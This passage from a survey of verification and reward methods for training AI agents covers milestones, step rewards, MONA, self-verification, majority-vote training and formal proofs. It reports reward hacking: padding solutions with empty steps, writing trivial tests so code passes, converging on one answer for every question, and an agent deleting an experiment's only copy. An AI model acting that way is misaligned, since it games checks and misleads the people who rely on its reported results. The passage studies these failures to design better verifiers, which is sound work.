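C's error occurs between two milestones. The third test ran before the agent changed the table, and the fourth only compares the report with the table. If the three rollouts formed a group, C would get the largest advantage despite its wrong answer. Adding the outcome reward would not change their order, because all three fail. Rerunning every test at the end removes C's lead over A but doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

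### Milestones in terminal tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies milestone scoring to 46 terminal tasks. In one task, the agent acts as a lawyer on four matters, with 70 stages and about 600 documents. A program grades each rollout once, after it ends, by inspecting the remaining files and outputs. The score is a weighted average over the milestones. Most of the weight goes to hidden tests, so an agent can't score well by handling only the visible examples.

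The researchers ran 17 models on every task, for a total of 782 runs. They counted a score of at least 0.95 as a pass, and only 50 runs reached it. Another 241 scored below 0.05. The remaining 491 runs, or 63 per cent of the total, made some progress that a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. In 14 runs, the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75 and time left, although hidden tests were still failing.

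In October, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. For 30 of the new tasks, they took a working program, such as one that validates security certificates, and ran it under different settings. The agent sees the results of six runs and has to write a program that behaves the same way on three hidden runs. Task builders get the correct answers by running the original program, so these tasks are much easier to produce than hand-designed ones.

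On these 30 tasks, the average pass-or-fail score was 0.22 and the average milestone score was 0.65. The researchers conclude that pass-or-fail scores miss a lot of progress. But the gap depends on what the milestones reward, and the paper doesn't specify the six stages it uses. If the early stages required only a program that runs and writes files in the right format, an agent could score well without reproducing much of the behaviour.

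The new version also runs the verifier every 30 minutes within a three-hour limit. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games and puzzles, where a later move can undo earlier work, as rollout C's second save did. Repeated checks can also leak hidden test data, so Li and colleagues had to isolate the grader from the agent and clear its records between checks.

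Checks during a run could save money if they identified runs worth stopping. The researchers estimate that the second and third hours accounted for 82 per cent of spending but only 42 per cent of the solved tasks. Stopping every run after an hour would save most of the money but lose many solutions. The estimate leaves out discounts for text that an agent sends to the model repeatedly, so it probably overstates the cost of the later hours.

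These benchmarks show that milestones can distinguish between failed attempts. Neither study trained an agent, so the results don't show that training on milestone scores produces a better one.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Milestones cover work that the builder wanted done. To catch other changes, a program can record every file before the agent starts and compare the records when it stops. If $s_0(x)$ is the content of file $x$ at the start and $s_T(x)$ its content at the end, the set of changed files is

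$$D=\{x : s_0(x)\neq s_T(x)\}.$$

The agent passes if every file in $D$ also belongs to $A$, the set of files it may change. In the bus-lane task, $A$ might include everything in an output folder but not the original trip records. This test doesn't require a particular final state, so the builder needs another test to check that the work is right.

The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space would fail this test, because the experiment's directory would lie outside $A$. Rollout C would pass, because an agent is allowed to rewrite its own results table. The comparison also doesn't check the order of events, so it could miss that an agent deleted a backup too early. It doesn't cover emails the agent has already sent, either. If the list is too strict, a changed log file or cache could make good work fail.

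*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar check inside the run. One model sets a subtask and its limits, a second carries it out, and a third audits the result with read-only tools. The auditor checks whether the subtask is finished, rather than relying on the second model's report, and looks for forbidden deletions and other suspicious changes. With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the pass rate rose from 69.7 to 77.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 2.8 to 8.3 per cent on 108 desktop tasks. The audit may account for only part of the gain, because the system also plans the work differently and starts each subtask with a short, clean record. The audit results guide the agent during the task and aren't used as a training reward, although they could be.

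### Scoring every step

Researchers first compared process and outcome supervision in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues measured wrong answers separately from wrong reasoning. Feedback on the final answer alone kept wrong answers rare and needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped keep errors out of the reasoning as well. The researchers recommended outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

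*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used human labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions. A model trained on such labels can estimate whether a new step is correct. Researchers mostly used these models to choose among finished solutions or to guide the search for a solution. Human labels would be expensive for long tasks, since an annotator who needs a minute per step would take more than eight hours to label one 500-step rollout.

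Later work found ways to produce the labels automatically. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Math-Shepherd as one such system. The usual method is to have a model continue from a given step several times and count how often it reaches the known answer. This removes the need for an annotator but requires an answer key and a lot of computation. Making eight continuations from every step of a 500-step rollout would take about a million more steps, the equivalent of 2,000 complete rollouts.

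Automatic labels also measure how often the model succeeds after a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a high label if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step gets a low one if the next part is hard. The labels also count a wrong result as a success if the final verifier accepts it.

### Collecting rewards for empty steps

A step-scoring model that is good at choosing among finished solutions can still fail as a training reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and adding a learned score for each step. This model solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct answers.

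The model had learned to write more steps. In one example, which asked for the tenth term of a sequence, steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" earned more than 0.9 each, though they contained no mathematics. Later steps consisted of a word such as "ready" or "nothing" and still earned between 0.1 and 0.2 each. The solution's total reward was about 146. The total reward also rose when the researchers themselves added nonsense steps to correct solutions.

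Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $s_k$ and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\,0).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the reward for "Solve" falls from 0.93 to 0, and the reward for "ready" falls from 0.12 to −0.78. Extra steps can no longer raise the total. The second remedy, Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. Adding up these differences cancels the middle scores and leaves only those at the ends, so the total stays bounded however long the solution is. The two remedies can also be used together.

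Both made training more stable on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But limiting a score doesn't make it more accurate. Clip also encourages the policy to write fewer steps, since each step can only lose points. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports that policies exploit step scores by padding their solutions and by writing extremely few steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists both as common forms of reward hacking, along with correct answers reached by wrong reasoning.

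Huang and colleagues add that most step-scoring models are poorly calibrated and score some intermediate steps too highly. They also report that step rewards help less with creative writing than with coding. This is a serious limitation because builders most want step scores for work without an answer key.

### Checking claims along the way

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that scores steps without a learned model. A program picks out objects in the rollout that it can check, such as a calculation, a citation or a version of some code, and applies a fixed rule to each. For mathematics, the rule recomputes stated equalities. For questions about several documents, it checks whether the source contains the passage that the agent relies on. The program has no information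 about whether the final answer is correct, and passing a check establishes only what that rule tests.

The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t=w\,E\,\mathbf{1}\{t=T\}+(1-w)\,p_t,$$

where $E$ is the outcome score, which counts only at the last step $T$, and $p_t$ is the score for the checks at step $t$. The process scores for a rollout add up to at most 1, so a policy can't earn unlimited reward by repeating itself. For the first 50 updates, $w$ is 1 and only the outcome counts. After that, the trainer draws a random $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group of rollouts.

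The researchers compared this method with the untrained model, ordinary GRPO, and GRPO with step scores from a language-model judge. In the table, the policy is Qwen3.5-4B and the judge is the larger Qwen3.5-9B.

| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | Outcome reward only (%) | Outcome and judge (%) | Outcome and rule checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about several documents) | 46.78 | 57.73 | 58.28 | 60.18 |
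| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.47 | 47.96 | 48.72 | 49.57 |
| MATH-Vision (mathematics with images) | 30.13 | 33.22 | 35.20 | 34.54 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 26.67 | 33.33 | 36.67 | 40.00 |
| AIME 2026 (contest mathematics) | 50.00 | 52.50 | 53.33 | 55.83 |

The rule checks beat the outcome reward on every benchmark. They also beat the judge on every benchmark except MATH-Vision, where the rules test whether the agent's image crops and claims are consistent but not whether it understood the picture. On AIME 2025, the gain over the outcome reward was two problems out of 30. HotpotQA gives stronger evidence because it has 7,405 questions. The gain there was about 180 correct answers. The paper lists only one random seed, but a different training algorithm, PPO, produced a similar gain on HotpotQA, from 55.10 to 57.60 per cent.

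Process rewards barely improved the agent's accuracy without an outcome reward. When rewarded only for finding the evidence that human annotators had marked, the agent answered 47.27 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, only slightly more than the untrained model. Adding the outcome reward raised the score to 61.40 per cent. The rule checks achieved about two-thirds of the gain from human-marked evidence without needing the annotations.

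This result matters for groups in which every rollout fails, because the process scores alone then determine the advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a trivial difference in checked claims can change the policy as much as a large one. For example, process scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 produce almost the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1.

Despite the paper's title, the rollouts were short, with a maximum of three to five steps. The paper acknowledges this and leaves longer tasks for later work. Its results support checking intermediate claims in general but are weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

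### Good steps that score badly

Milestones reflect one person's idea of how to do the job. Suppose rollout D of the bus-lane task averages each of the two files separately instead of combining them, subtracts one average from the other, and correctly reports a saving of 3 minutes. D fails the first two tests and scores 0.50, while rollout A, which got the answer backwards, scores 0.75. Huang and colleagues describe the same fault in training setups that compare an agent with a single reference path and give no credit for other correct solutions.

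A trainer can give the final result priority over the milestones. For example, any correct report could score 1 and any other rollout half its milestone score, so D would get 1 and A 0.375. This works only if the final check is reliable. A trainer could also reward the process only in rollouts that succeed, but A and B would then have equal scores again. The rule checks of Xu, Pei and colleagues don't require a particular route, but an agent still gets process rewards only for the kinds of claim that the rules cover.

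Other steps score badly because their value appears only later. An agent might spend its first 30 steps writing a program to test its own work and earn no credit under any of the four milestones. Similarly, in a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

A scorer can account for delayed benefits by estimating how much a step improves the chance of eventual success, as in *Rewarding Progress*, a method that Xu, Pei and colleagues describe. But if the final check has a flaw, the scorer would also reward a step that prepares the agent to exploit the flaw, because that step improves the chance of passing the check.

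### Approval instead of later results

To remove this incentive, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that training should ignore what a step leads to. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

$$r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

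In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same output, so trivial code could pass them. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Another training method, MONA, gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later success, so writing easy tests brought no benefit. The model's training reward was lower with MONA, but its code did much better on the separate tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

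By contrast, Xu, Pei and colleagues credit each step with the process scores of all the steps after it, so an early step can still gain credit by making later claims easier to verify.

Training with MONA loses good strategies along with bad ones. If an overseer hadn't understood AlphaGo's Move 37, they would have withheld approval, and training would not have reinforced the move. MONA also rules out labels made by continuing an attempt from a given step, because those labels depend on later outcomes. The approval can come from a person, a learned model or a written rule, but each step needs its own judgement, so eight rollouts of 500 steps would need 4,000. Farquhar and colleagues found that approval with better foresight improves the policy, although even noisy approval can work well.

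MONA doesn't prevent an agent from winning approval for a single bad step, and it can't remove a habit of cheating that the agent learned elsewhere. The experiments with language models had only two steps, and the longer ones took place in a simple grid world. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

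A step in a long task can also be hard to judge without seeing its results. In rollout C, the agent removed unusually long trips. This is a routine step in data analysis, and a busy overseer might well approve it. The overseer would have to know how it changed the averages to realize that it hid more than half of the time the bus lane had saved.

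## Whether models can strengthen the verifiers that train them

A busy overseer might approve removing the longest bus trips, but a language model that recalculated the averages after every edit could catch the mistake. If models judge work better than they produce it, a trainer could use a model's judgement to improve its answers, then use the improved model as a better judge. Huang and colleagues hope for a cycle of this kind, in which a powerful generator (the model that produces the answers) acts as a verifier and helps train an even more powerful one.

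The cycle can start only if a model can at least sometimes tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this ability with what it calls the generation–verification gap.

### Discarding the answers a model rejects

Suppose a model answers a problem 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then rereads each answer, without an answer key, and accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. If it keeps only the 56 answers it accepted, its accuracy rises from 40 to 57 per cent. The gap is this increase of 17 percentage points, which comes from the model's own judgement.

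In general, for a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, which may be the same model,

$$\operatorname{gap}(f,g)=U\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-U(f).$$

$U$ is the average true quality of the answers, which in the example is the share that are right. The verifier assigns a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$ to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and the function $w$ turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the generator after reweighting, which produces each answer with a probability proportional to $f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y))$. Researchers need an answer key to calculate $U$, but the model doesn't have access to the key.

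If the model's success rate is $p$ and its false-accept and false-reject rates are again $a$ and $b$, the gap is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(1-a-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}.$$

In the example, $p$ and $a$ are both 0.4 and $b$ is 0.2. The gap is positive whenever $a+b$ is below 1, which is also the condition for a noisy reward to favour right answers on average.

Training the model on the accepted answers should bring its accuracy close to 57 per cent. If its judgement stayed equally accurate, a second round would raise that to 73 per cent and a third to 84. But the wrong answers that survive are the ones the model judges to be right. Once it accepts 80 per cent of both right and wrong answers, further rounds do not raise its accuracy.

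Song and colleagues saw this happen with four Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model also became less likely over the rounds to get at least one right answer in many attempts. It may have been discarding rare right answers that it couldn't recognize as right.

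### Where the gap appears

The gap depends on the model as well as the task. On mathematics, Song and colleagues found that nearly all methods of having a model check its own answers gave the smallest models no improvement. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned before giving a score, although they most often gave themselves 10 out of 10. When models reasoned before scoring, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute.

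Trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles gave very different results. The table shows the Qwen-2 models' accuracy before filtering and the gap in percentage points.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy (%) | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

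A model that has never learned who wrote a book has little to go on when it checks its own guess. Sudoku solutions are the standard example of something easy to check, yet only the largest models could check them well enough to benefit. The researchers suspect that models see plenty of mathematical checking during pretraining but very little Sudoku checking. A task that is easy to check in theory can therefore still be hard for a particular model to check, though newer models may do better than these, which date from 2024 or earlier.

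Song and colleagues also had models judge one another's answers. A larger verifier widened the gap, while a more capable generator narrowed it, because its mistakes were harder to detect. A fixed verifier therefore becomes less useful as the generator improves.

### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between what a model can verify and what it can generate. A factual gap exists when a model can recognize a correct name but can't recall it, a computational gap when it can check a Sudoku grid but can't fill one in, and an aesthetic gap when it can recognize better prose than it can write. Researchers can measure the first two gaps against correct answers, but they have no such standard for prose. This makes it hardest to tell whether a model has become a better verifier of aesthetic work, where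 better verifiers are most needed.

To study the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. More training usually closed the gap, but training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to recall the invented facts declined faster than their ability to recognize them.

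Commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50 per cent of the time. It accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of altered ones. If it judged its own answers equally well and discarded the ones it rejected, 87 per cent of the remaining answers would be correct.

The two studies tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the near-zero gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers, which a model is presumably more inclined to believe. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could choose among their own answers, so the 87 per cent probably overstates how well they would do it. The amount of training data on each fact also matters, because a model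 can neither recall nor recognize a fact with too little data and can do both with enough.

A verifier may also keep accepting outdated answers when facts change. After the researchers replaced one invented answer with another, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A policy trained against such a verifier could receive full reward for outdated information. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder form of this mistake with music charts. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

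### Rewarding answers that agree

A model can also grade its answers without rereading them, by counting how often each one occurs. Suppose it attempts a problem 32 times and answers "42" in 14 attempts, "36" in 10 and something else in the other 8. Training treats 42 as correct, so the 14 attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The method requires answers short enough for a program to compare, so it can't directly grade an essay or a health plan.

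In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new contest problems as before training. On two of the sets, it essentially matched the best results of training with an answer key. On the third and hardest, DAPO, it reached about 75 per cent of the final performance of that method.

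Performance on DAPO peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because the reward measures only agreement, giving the same answer to every question maximizes it.

A model may even work out the right answer and then discard it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. Both answers earned full marks because every other attempt at each question also ended in 0.

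Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO was enough, but somebody has to supply those answers.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Training became more stable and worked about as well, but the labels could no longer improve with the model.
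- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse and brought performance close to that of training with an answer key on the full set. The majority's size can identify easy problems without an answer key, but the method leaves out the problems where the model has most to learn.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, rewarding the majority answer eventually makes the model give its most likely answer every time, whether or not it is right. Yet the method can work even on problems where the majority is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by considering a whole batch of prompts together.

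All the prompts in a batch change the same network. In batches of 64 to 128, each prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's response to that prompt. If the wrong labels push the network in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the effects of the right labels add up. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

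The researchers compared rewards by measuring the cosine of the angle between the update each one produced and the update from an answer key. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewards from majority votes had an estimated cosine of 0.997. Reversing about 20 per cent of the answer key's verdicts at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule, which failed the longest right answers and passed the shortest wrong ones, reduced it to 0.29. This supports the distinction between random and systematic verifier errors.

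Even so, the votes didn't fully replace the answer key. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps and tested its majority answers on MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with votes and to 84.5 with an answer key. They did only two runs with each reward, and the gap between the methods after ten steps was smaller than the difference between runs.

These results are consistent with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed after hundreds of steps. Answering 0 to every question is an error that all prompts share, so it doesn't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues found that even over nine steps, the errors were slightly correlated across prompts and so accumulated a little faster than random errors would.

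The two groups disagree about the value of fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but provided much less of the update that an answer key would give. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels worked about as well as fresh ones. They used a different model and compared final accuracy instead of the direction of individual updates, so the two findings could both be right.

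### Writing tasks for a solver

If a model can grade its own answers, another model can write the questions. *R-Zero* (2025) alternates between training two models, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers to a question differ. The Solver then trains on a filtered set of those questions, treating its most common answer to each as correct. Over three rounds, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points.

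According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a stronger model judged 79 per cent of the majority answers used as the answer key to be right in the first round, but only 63 per cent in the third. One of the researchers acknowledged that this is a fundamental problem for the approach.

The problem arises because the Challenger is rewarded for questions that divide the Solver's answers. Such questions can be good for learning, but a majority vote is least reliable on them. As the Challenger improves, it therefore finds more questions that the verifier can't grade. The wrong labels may do little harm if they are unrelated to one another, but neither model is rewarded for keeping them unrelated.

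Other systems give the models an outside source to rely on. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one model to propose and solve coding tasks, and a Python interpreter checks the results by running code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a question writer and a solver from the same starting model, and both depend on an external search system. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adapts R-Zero's method by showing examples from people to the Challenger and mixing human tasks with generated ones.

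In Absolute Zero, the model gets better at proposing and solving tasks during training, but the Python interpreter that checks its answers does not improve.

### Combining several weak checks

A trainer can strengthen a verifier without retraining it by adding a second one. In the example with 40 right and 60 wrong answers, one check accepted 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so 57 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. If a second check is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both checks will accept about 26 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which raises that share to 73 per cent. A second check that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first would leave it at 57 per cent.

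Song and colleagues tested this with three ways of asking a model to check its own work. One used the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct", and the other two had it reason first, then give either a verdict or a score. The methods' scores were only weakly correlated, even within the same model. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, each method alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and all three together gave 3.65.

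Adding verification methods didn't always help. The smallest Qwen-2 model had a gap of 3.39 points with the first method alone and 3.11 with all three, because the other two were nearly uninformative. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, addresses this by estimating each verifier's accuracy and giving the more accurate ones more weight. It can estimate much of this from how often the verifiers agree. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the verifiers make, and training strongly rewards a policy for finding one.

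### Training a proof checker with a prover

A trainer can also teach the verifier directly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that this doesn't require making the model a better generator. The proof covers reward models that score an answer by how much more likely training has made it. Such a model can learn to score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, while its chance of producing a right answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores. With $\delta=\beta$, a chance of one in a billion would rise to at most about one in 370 million.

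A program can label a verifier's training examples when the answers are routes on a map, but not when they are proofs in ordinary mathematical language. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), researchers at DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored. They also checked whether the faults it reported were real, since a verifier can score a bad proof correctly but invent its faults. They then used the verifier to reward a prover, and also rewarded the prover for assessing its own proofs accurately.

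As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to grade. The researchers therefore ran many checks on each difficult new proof and used the combined verdicts as labels to train the next verifier. Using a lot of computation on each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard exam for university students.

This is close to the cycle that Huang and colleagues hope for, but it began with expert labels in a field where experts largely agree on what makes a proof correct. The automatic labels also rely on repeated checks catching what a single check would miss. Repeated checks can correct occasional oversights, but if the verifier always misses a certain kind of gap, running it 64 times will produce the same wrong label with more apparent confidence.

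### Giving a weaker judge a smaller question

Huang and colleagues also suggest that a strong generator could split a complex task into smaller problems whose intermediate solutions a weaker verifier can check. They mention policy-making and creative work as possible uses but report no experiment. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed an earlier method of this type, in which two models argue for opposite answers and each tries to show the judge a flaw in the other's case. The judge may then have to settle only one disputed step instead of the entire question. RLAC's critic similarly narrows the check when it names one doubtful claim in a biography.

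Both methods assume that a wrong answer contains a part that is clearly wrong. Suppose a city asks whether its bus lane is worth the cost. A model estimates the benefit by multiplying 20 figures, such as the number of buses a day, the passengers on each and the value of a minute saved. If every figure is 5 per cent too high, the result is too high by a factor of

$$1.05^{20}\approx 2.65.$$

A judge who accepts any figure within 10 per cent of the truth would approve all 20. An opposing model could point out that every figure is off in the same direction, but the judge would have to consider the whole estimate again to weigh that objection.

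A single serious flaw can be just as hard to find in a long enough argument. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. The judge then sees a long argument and an objection that nobody can make precise. A judge who rejected every such argument would also reject long arguments that are sound.

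Some qualities of a work can't be judged by checking its parts separately. A judge might approve each chapter of a novel even though the plot makes no sense or the same scene appears twice. Someone has to read the entire book to notice these flaws, which splitting the task was supposed to avoid.

### Formal proof

A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so small errors can't accumulate over a long proof, and persuasive wording has no effect. The program also doesn't have to improve along with the prover, because the same rules apply no matter how sophisticated the proof is. A prover can therefore train against it for a long time with little risk of learning to make bad arguments look good.

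The remaining risk, as with Erdős's problems, is a faulty translation of the question. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translation into Lean leaves out "greater than 2", the number 2 disproves the formal version, because the smallest sum of two primes is 4. Lean would correctly accept a short disproof, but the real conjecture would still be open. Similarly, if a statement's assumptions contradict each other, a prover can derive any conclusion from them.

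Training makes such mistakes more serious. A policy rewarded for every accepted proof will earn rewards most easily on badly translated statements, and each mistake stays the same on every attempt. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it takes someone who understands both the formal statement and the question.

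A model could do the translation, and a second model could translate the result back into English to compare with the original. But the second model might repeat the first one's misreading, and no program can establish that an English sentence and a formal statement mean the same thing. Formal proof therefore shifts the difficulty from checking the proof to checking the translation, which is shorter.

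In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A complete Lean proof can save a mathematician much of the work of checking a manuscript, because they can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the text instead of following the whole argument.

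Even with a perfect translation, Lean can confirm only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. People still have to judge whether the result is new and whether other mathematicians will find it useful. A laboratory that wanted to train a model to write important mathematics would need another verifier for those qualities.
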